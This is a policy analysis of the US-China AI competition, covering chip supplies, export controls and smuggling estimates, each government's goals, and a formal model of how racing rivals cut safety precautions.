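Power shortages could therefore slow the United States without letting China overtake it. If half of Nvidia's 2026 chips sat idle for lack of electricity, the other half would still have thirteen times the computing power of Huawei's output. China's advantage in electricity would matter much more if it could get large numbers of chips, either from Nvidia or from Chinese chipmakers that had solved their memory problem.

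### Why the models are closer than the chips

American developers lead their Chinese rivals by six to nine months, according to Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November 2026 article by Dan Wang for the Hoover Institution. Stanford's AI Index found a much smaller gap. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead, and the two countries had traded first place several times since early 2025. *US vs China* combines the index with the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the answer they prefer. It cautions that such votes do not measure how well a model works as an agent or in a specialised field. A model whose answers are just as popular can still be worse at a long programming task.

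Both comparisons may also understate the American lead, because they rely on released models. Parrack notes that OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns, and outsiders can't rank a model they have never used. Six to nine months is the better estimate for demanding work, but it is more a common judgement among analysts than a precise measurement.

The American lead of six to nine months is still smaller than the difference in chips alone would imply. Training runs grow fivefold a year, so if Chinese developers had the same methods as American ones and runs a tenth the size, they would be about 17 months behind. A lead of six to nine months corresponds to American runs only about two to three times as large.

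One reason is that no single American developer has all of the country's computing power. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that a country's position depends on how much computing power it concentrates in a single project, and that China could catch up by pooling its chips. A project that used every chip in China would have had about as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025. But it would have left no chips for anyone else in China, and Chinese companies compete with one another as fiercely as American ones do. American developers also use much of their computing power to serve customers. About half of OpenAI's went to inference in 2025.

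China has enough computing power for a single large training run. A run close in size to the largest publicly known one takes 4 × 10^26 operations. Horinger's chips could perform these in a little under five months if they reached 40% of their peak speed, which is optimistic with Huawei's software. Colossus 2 could do the same in about ten days, and its owner could use the rest of the five months for experiments or a much bigger run.

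Extra computing power also speeds up research less than proportionally, because experiments run at the same time cannot build on one another's results. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast. That is close to the square root of 3.5, and if the same relationship holds, a tenfold advantage in computing power would make research only about three times as fast.

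Chinese developers have also worked hard to reduce the number of chips they need. Chan testified to a US House committee that they focus on efficient models partly because they have limited access to large-scale computing power and capital. Anthropic attributes the small gap to Chinese talent, but also to loopholes in export controls and the copying of American models' outputs. Anthropic competes with these developers and wants stricter controls, so it has an interest in stressing the loopholes and copying. Copying helps a follower keep up more than it helps the follower move ahead, so the time China needs to catch up may well be longer than the American lead.

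The gap in chips should affect how much AI each country can use more than how good its best models are. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim predicted in 2025 that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that the larger American stock of chips would still give the United States an economic and strategic advantage. A country needs only one large cluster to train a leading model, but it needs chips for every copy that people and companies run. Parrack estimates that with equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. China's H20 chips, which have a lot of memory, would narrow that ratio somewhat.

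## Have American export controls slowed China?

American export controls have probably halved China's share of the world's AI chips, but they have done much less to hold back its models. Chinese companies made up part of the shortfall by smuggling chips and renting them abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled and rented chips provided about half of the computing power that Chinese developers used at the end of 2025. Some also trained their models on the outputs of American ones. The US government restricted renting only in November 2026, so nobody has yet seen how the controls work with that restriction in place. The Chinese government has also kept out Nvidia chips that the US government was willing to let China buy.

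### From banning sales to restricting rentals

On October 7, 2022, the US Department of Commerce began requiring a licence to sell China the best AI chips and the machines that make them. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the policy a landmark in US-China relations. The rule applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100, kept their full speed for AI arithmetic, and sold these versions in China as the A800 and H800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticizes the rule for relying so heavily on link speed and points out that a developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

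In October 2023 the department stopped using link speed as a test, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* reported. The main measure became total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Restrictions on chips as large as the H100 now began at a TPP of 2,400. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368. In December 2024 the department also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei had been buying from South Korea.

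American policy then changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20, and in July it let sales resume. Later that year, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory.

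A rule of January 15, 2026 put this into effect. Officials used to refuse licences for such chips by default and now consider each application separately, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users. Sellers must also identify the final users and stop outsiders from using the chips remotely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) questions whether officials can enforce these conditions.

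Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule may have opened another gap. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs the controls, issued guidance on May 31 that companies with a Chinese parent need a licence wherever they are. The bureau says this has been the rule since 2023. It is unclear how many chips the subsidiaries bought.

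The newest rule, in force since November 19, 2026, covers the renting of computing power. A supplier now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains this limit in detail. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which at 40% of their peak speed would need more than 40 years for a training run of 4 × 10^26 operations. Chinese developers can therefore still rent enough for small experiments, but not for training a leading model.

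The limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres that work as one. Operators already over the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

### What is in force, and what Congress may add

| What a Chinese company might want | American rule in December 2026 | In practice |
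|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips | Officials refuse licences by default | Smugglers supply some |
| H200 chips | Officials decide case by case | Nvidia has stopped shipping them, and Beijing restricts imports |
| A large rented cluster abroad | Licence needed above about 760 H100s | Existing operators have until February 2027 to get a licence |
| High-bandwidth memory | Licence needed | Huawei uses old stock, smuggled memory and the first Chinese supplies |
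| The most advanced lithography machines | No sales | SMIC works with older machines |

Congress is close to making the rules stricter. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026), published on December 9, reports that the House's final version of the annual defence bill includes three export control bills and that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Officials already refuse such sales, so the act would mainly prevent them from changing that policy, as they did with the H200. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the H200 would remain available case by case.

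The Match Act targets chipmaking equipment, including machines from the Dutch company ASML. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to be able to report their location. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar bill removed from the defence package. This time the company has less influence, because senators have been questioning its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling.

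The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. It would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The November rule regulates it indirectly, through the export and transfer of the chips.

### China's replies

The Chinese government has responded partly by refusing American chips. When Washington let H20 sales resume in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports, and sales did not recover. Much the same happened with the H200. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). But *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access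 in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that H200 deliveries were still negligible in July.

In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were then in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

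The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25. Even at $20,000 each, a low price for an H200, that would pay for only 120,000 chips. Either most of the chips in Hong Kong still belonged to Nvidia or its distributors, or the figure is too high. If the figure is right, Beijing was holding back computing power equal to about a third of what mainland China had at the end of 2025.

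Beijing probably adopted this policy to guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which it also subsidizes. The policy hurts Chinese AI companies because they need more computing power than Chinese chipmakers can supply.

China has also begun to build its own export controls. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but not to offer them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases. It would do little to slow American developers, who don't depend on unpublished Chinese technology, but it would give Beijing something to bargain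 with.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the computing power in China. Smuggling roughly tripled, from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

Smugglers typically buy servers through a company outside China that can legally own them, then send them to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total smuggled in two ways, by counting chips that went missing outside China and by measuring the market for banned chips inside the country.

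The first method starts from diversions alleged in court cases and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

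Epoch AI then adjusts the total for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling. The last adjustment has the largest effect. For example, if the known cases brought chips equivalent to 150,000 H100s into China, an 80% detection rate would imply a true total of about 190,000. A 25% rate would imply 600,000, and a 10% rate would imply 1.5 million. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% and uses 25% as its middle value, partly because investigators catch about that share of tax evasion. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than tax evasion, and nobody has the data to say which.

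The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the chips each one sells. Selling banned chips is legal there, so reporters could ask dealers directly. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock the chips. Sales per dealer are much harder to estimate, and Epoch AI's range is about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gives a middle estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first.

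ChinaTalk's lower estimate of about 450,000 offers only limited support for Epoch AI's estimate, because both it and Epoch AI's second method build on the same earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price of the Supermicro servers, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's lower bound of 290,000 for all routes looks plausible, since Malaysia is only one of them. The upper bound depends almost entirely on assumptions about unobserved smuggling.

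### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have rented restricted chips since the early days of the controls. iFlytek, a speech recognition company under US sanctions, used Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Renting was much safer than smuggling because it was generally legal, although the Commerce Department now disputes that some earlier arrangements were legal.

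ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million rented H100-equivalents is very uncertain, because cloud companies don't publish figures on their Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a possible range of 670,000 to 9 million. The higher figure is more than half of the computing power the big American cloud companies own, so it is better read as an upper limit than a likely amount.

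The November rule seems to have affected the market quickly. Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7% within weeks, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19. The departure of large Chinese customers would explain the fall, though a drop of that size could have other causes.

The rule does not stop foreigners from using Chinese models on American chips. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Chinese developers can therefore gain users abroad without having computing power there.

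### What the controls have cost China

China's share of new AI chips has fallen since the controls began. In November 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and a few other restricted countries had been providing 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. About 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, even counting the chips China makes itself. These figures are only roughly comparable, since one measures revenue and the other computing power, and American spending has grown so fast that China's share might have fallen without the controls. But Chinese companies were clearly willing to buy far more chips than they got.

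China's share of the world's AI computing power was about 9% at the end of 2025 and is probably still falling. In 2026 China might add 880,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei, 200,000 from smaller Chinese makers, 120,000 from licensed H200s and, if smuggling continued at the 2025 rate, another 480,000. The total of about 1.7 million would be 7% of what Nvidia alone should ship that year, and a smaller share of all the new chips worldwide.

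The effect on Chinese models is harder to find. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In November 2026, people familiar with Moonshot said its usual six months between major releases could become a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another leading developer, missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule could push the release into 2027. The forecasts of delay came from anonymous sources a week after the rule took effect, and companies that want the rule relaxed would have reason to exaggerate the harm.

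Chinese developers have reduced the effect of the controls by training more efficiently. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because it sends the token to a few specialised parts of the network. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than 1% of what xAI used for Grok 4 the following year. But DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. V3 therefore reflects a badly drawn limit as well as good engineering, and it does not show what a Chinese developer can do without American chips.

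Developers can also save computing power through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They send the stronger model many questions, often difficult ones in mathematics or programming, and train their own model to produce similar answers. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each total 5 billion tokens, about a three-thousandth of the text used to train V3. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the expensive part, finding out how to produce good answers. The developer copying it still needs a capable model to start from.

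OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to block distillation, and this seems to be working. A source told Reuters that better safeguards were part of the reason for GLM-5.5's delay. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports similar trouble at DeepSeek. So some of the recent slowdown comes from American companies protecting their models rather than from export controls. Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, built on an older model with 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size, which, if true, would offset part of the delay.

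### Do leaks or Chinese chips explain China's progress?

Supporters of the controls argue that China has kept up because of the leaks, which by ChinaTalk's figures provided about half of its developers' computing power. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that only two of the models it counted as developed entirely in China were trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is weak.

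Opponents answer that developers cut off from Nvidia by the controls have to use Huawei's chips, and that their payments and bug reports help Huawei make better ones. Huang, who has an obvious commercial interest, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Chinese chipmakers have also beaten expectations. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, although the controls were supposed to hold China at 14 or 16 nanometres, where circuits are larger and less efficient.

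The controls strengthened China's desire for its own chips, as their opponents say, but selling China more Nvidia chips now would probably not weaken it. Beijing has been funding chipmakers since 2014, and it turned down both the H20 and the H200. After so many changes in American policy, no Chinese official could sensibly rely on Nvidia's supply. Huawei is also limited mainly by memory, not by a lack of customers, and the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment make that limit harder to overcome. Through about 2028, then, the controls probably deprive China of more computing power than they encourage it to produce. After that, the net effect depends on how fast Chinese companies learn to make lithography machines and memory.

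The rental rule offers a way to test the two arguments. If the US government enforces it, developers that rent abroad, such as Moonshot, will lose much of their computing power after February 2027. Others, such as iFlytek, already train on Huawei's chips. If the renters' releases slow down and the others' do not, the leaks were an important part of China's progress. Because the safeguards against distillation affect both groups, the comparison would also help to separate their effect from the rule's.

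If the Chinese companies that rent computing power switch to Huawei's chips within a year or so and keep up their pace, the case that export controls speed up China's self-sufficiency becomes much stronger. Huawei would need to produce far more chips for that to happen. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2028 to be about 1% of Nvidia's without foreign memory. If it reached 5% or 10% with Chinese memory, the controls would have gained the United States much less time than their supporters expected.

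## Are the two countries trying to build the same thing?

The leading developers in both countries are trying to build much the same thing, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Their governments' goals differ more. The US government wants to stay ahead of China in every kind of AI, while the Chinese government mainly wants AI used throughout its economy, running on chips that no foreign government can withhold. There is little public evidence that Beijing has made superintelligence a national goal, though it supports some of the companies and institutes that pursue general AI.

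### What Washington means by winning

In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the main American strategy paper, three of President Trump's senior advisers write that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must win it as it won the space race. The space race had a clear finish line, the Moon, but the advisers name nothing comparable for AI. They expect the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" to set global standards and gain the most, economically and militarily. By an ecosystem they seem to mean everything from chips to applications, including what other countries build on American technology.

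America's AI Action Plan calls for the United States to have the most powerful AI systems. But it identifies slow adoption, especially in large organisations and in fields such as healthcare, as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI. It also recommends that defence and intelligence officials regularly compare how far American, rival and enemy security agencies have adopted AI tools. A country could come first on that measure without having the best model.

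Trump has made the race sound more important without making its goal any clearer. In July 2026 he said that the United States must stay ahead of China and that AI would matter more in the long run than the internet (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). In September he said the winner would gain a decisive global advantage (Innocent, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*, 2026).

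On September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, explains that the order applies the new name to whatever US law already defines as AI, although it sounds like a new goal. A spam filter could count as super intelligence under that definition. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a better one for Congress. Until the government adopts it, the "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October is a task force on AI in general. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) describes it as meant to keep America in the lead. An official in Beijing could easily mistake the name for a plan to build superintelligence.

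Some people in Washington do want such a plan. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, a lower bar than superintelligence. The proposal was not binding, but its goal was much clearer than that of the White House's plan.

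### What Beijing says it wants

The Chinese government's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan called for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council issued in August 2025, is more specific and mostly about using AI. It calls for AI devices, agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation.

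The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, has a similar emphasis. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that the plan prioritizes "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. It also calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, above all in semiconductors.

In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI, telling the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should concentrate on mastering advanced chips and basic software and direct AI towards practical applications. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which he launched in 2023, calls for AI always to remain under human control.

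A government that calls for human control of AI could still try to build superintelligence and insist that it obey. American officials also call for human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November 2026 of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But neither country signed the call for binding safety measures that the leaders of more than 20 other countries made in September, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

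### Is Beijing after superintelligence?

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve many industries and services, as electricity did, rather than AGI. He cites as evidence the national programmes and what Chinese companies do. Most leading Chinese companies let anyone download their models, which brings in less money than selling access but spreads the models faster. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads. Local governments help pay for laboratories where human operators generate training data for robots, and the company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

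Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Chan acknowledges that Chinese developers focus on efficiency and adoption partly because they are short of chips. He also told the committee that the United States would have a decisive advantage if the contest depended only on computing power and a race to AGI. The Chinese government therefore has good reason to prefer a different contest, regardless of what it would do with ten times as many chips.

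Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips is harder to explain away. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and thought coming second would be a disaster, would hardly turn them down. But the refusal is better evidence about Beijing's urgency than about its long-term goals. If Chinese leaders think superintelligence is fifteen years away, building up their own chipmakers first would be a sensible way to pursue it.

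Putting AI to wide use also overlaps with pursuing general intelligence. A model that can run a factory's purchasing department for a week has to plan, write software and recover from mistakes, skills that American developers also want on the way to AGI. Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that some Chinese researchers think combining models with robots is a better route to general intelligence than improving models alone. Wang is not sure they are right. If they are, a robotics programme could also be an AGI programme.

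### What the companies want and what the state pays for

Several Chinese developers state more ambitious goals than their government does. Liang Wenfeng has repeatedly said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and said the ultimate aim was a superintelligence that could improve itself. Wu's rivals in California state similar goals. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI at superintelligence, and Meta named its main AI laboratory after the idea.

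The companies chose these goals themselves and have mostly paid for the work with their own money. Liang financed DeepSeek's early work from his hedge fund, and Alibaba has income from its shopping and cloud businesses. Talking about superintelligence also helps executives attract researchers and investors. Wu was speaking at a conference for Alibaba's cloud customers, and he announced more spending on data centres in the same speech.

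The Chinese state has given some support to general AI. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of question. The next month, the city of Beijing used it in the title of a set of support measures. Those measures dealt largely with computing power, data and large language models, and with uses such as medicine and government services, so the city probably meant general-purpose AI.

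The Chinese state explicitly funds work on AGI at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which it has backed since 2020. The institute's director, Song-Chun Zhu, proposed in 2023 that China treat AGI as it once treated its nuclear weapons and first satellite. But Zhu doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and favours systems that learn from little data. Chinese state funding for AGI therefore does not necessarily support a race in computing power.

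State investors have also bought into companies that do train large models. In March 2025, funds linked to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into Zhipu, now called Z.AI, whose stated aim is AGI. OpenAI plans to spend that much on computing power about every two days in 2026. City governments invest in promising companies partly to bring jobs and tax revenue, so these stakes are weak evidence of what Xi wants. The state's support for chips and electricity is much larger, and it would help a superintelligence project as much as it helps factories and hospitals.

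### Can talk of a race create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, and that acting as if it were could bring such a race about. He and Stephen Cave had warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even without a real one, because it makes rivals feel insecure and less willing to cooperate.

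According to this argument, American officials who believe China is racing restrict its access to chips and avoid regulating their own companies. Chinese officials conclude that the United States wants to hold their country back, so they spend more on chips. American officials then cite that spending as proof that China is racing.

Parts of this have happened. Chan testified that American controls on Huawei and lithography machines, and later on AI chips, made semiconductor self-sufficiency a priority throughout the Chinese state. In September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails for AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. The Action Plan also cites the race as a reason to cut regulation.

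But Chan's evidence is about export controls, which officials could have imposed for military reasons without any talk of a race. China's plans to lead the world in chips and AI also date from 2014 and 2017, well before the 2022 controls. The loop has probably sped up the contest in chips but did not start it. It explains even less of what American developers do, because companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete fiercely with one another and would do so even without Chinese rivals.

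The main reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that a government can change its mind faster than anyone can build a chip factory. Xi could adopt superintelligence as a goal in a single meeting. Even with the best equipment and plenty of experience, TSMC took more than three years from breaking ground on its first Arizona factory to reaching volume production. If the United States gave up its lead in chips because Beijing seemed uninterested in superintelligence, and Beijing then changed course, the United States could not quickly regain that lead. On this view, American policy should depend on what China could do, whatever its leaders say they want.

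Chip production expands slowly, which is also a reason for the United States not to hurry. If Beijing changed its mind, it would still be short of chips. Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. Beijing could move faster by taking chips from other users and pooling them, perhaps within months, in a project nearly as large as OpenAI's. Washington would therefore have years of warning before China could outbuild the United States, but perhaps only months before a single Chinese project could rival an American developer's.

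So the reply is a good argument for keeping the controls on chipmaking equipment, which preserve that warning time, but a much weaker one for building as fast as possible now.

### The missile gap

The United States has overestimated a rival before. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and it was the United States that had more missiles.

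The United States nevertheless deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The false belief was only one cause, since the air force wanted even more missiles and Kennedy had promised to build them. The Soviet Union then built up its own force, and by about 1970 it had more long-range missiles than the United States.

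The missile race is only partly comparable to the AI race. American officials in the late 1950s feared they were behind the Soviet Union in missiles, while the government's summary of *America's AI Action Plan* describes the United States as the world leader in data centres, hardware and models. Unlike Minuteman missiles, data centres also earn money, so companies would build many of them even without a foreign rival.

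The uncertainty about plans is much the same, though, and may be harder to resolve now. A satellite can photograph a launcher or a data centre, but a data centre for superintelligence looks just like one for online shopping. The Action Plan calls for intelligence agencies to collect more information on foreign AI projects. Knowing who controls the largest Chinese clusters, and what they train there, would do more to prevent another missile gap than counting chips.

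### Where the word "race" fits

The word "race" describes the publicity around scientific supercomputing better than the engineering. Scientific supercomputing has the clearest measure of who is ahead, because the TOP500 ranks machines on the same test. But Chinese laboratories stayed out of the ranking for years while they went on building, so first place was evidently not what they needed most.

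In AI chips, the United States wants to keep a large lead, and China wants to stop depending on American suppliers. China could reach its goal with far fewer chips than the United States has, as long as it made them at home. Its refusal of Nvidia's H200 chip makes sense only if independence is the goal. The two governments are competing over supply more than over who owns the most chips, and each one's gains alarm the other.

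The word "race" fits AI models best, at least for the companies. Developers in both countries want the most capable general model and watch one another's releases closely, and some on each side say they are aiming for superintelligence. The US government largely treats this race as its own. The Chinese government seems content for now with models a few months behind the best, as long as its industries can use them.

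## Why would rivals take fewer safety precautions?

Rivals may take fewer safety precautions because precautions slow them down, which can let someone else win. In formal models, this pressure is strongest when the rivals are close in ability, the winner takes nearly everything and each would hate to see the other win. It disappears when cutting corners is so likely to ruin whoever does it that it is no longer worth the risk. The experimental evidence is more limited. People in a simulated race tended to match a rival's carelessness, but there was only weak evidence that falling behind made them careless, and the experiment had no comparison group that played without a rival.

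### How a leader ends up cutting safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem, which predates the current race. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so any increase in safety reduces a team's speed by the same amount. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

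A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team dislikes losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by a gap, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up has two options:

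- It can stay behind. The leader's AI is safe with probability s, and the runner-up then gets 1 − e, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
- It can overtake. To do so it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so its expected payoff is about s − Δ.

The runner-up stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give without the algebra. With a gap of 0.2, it works out as follows:

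| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Runner-up's payoff if it stays behind | Runner-up's payoff if it overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns are equal because the leader takes just enough risk that overtaking isn't worthwhile for the runner-up. At an enmity of 0.8, the leader accepts a 75% chance of disaster, although it is ahead and knows exactly how dangerous its choice is. If it were any safer, the runner-up would be willing to win with a safety level of about 0.05. The leader takes risks to keep out a rival that would take more, which is much the same reasoning as the American argument for staying ahead of China.

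Strictly, Δ/e is the safest of several equilibria, or sets of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The runner-up could choose even less safety and force the leader to reduce its own, to as low as 0.2 in this example. But the runner-up would then be worse off winning than losing, so the leader has little reason to take the threat seriously.

### More teams and more information

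In the full model, chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum. When the maximum is low, the teams have similar skills and cutting corners decides the race. When it is high, skill usually decides it. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster at an enmity of 0.5:

| What each team knows | Maximum 0.5, two teams | Maximum 0.5, five teams | Maximum 2, two teams | Maximum 2, five teams |
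|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row of this table. When capabilities are public, this is because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. The effect can reverse when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With a maximum of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

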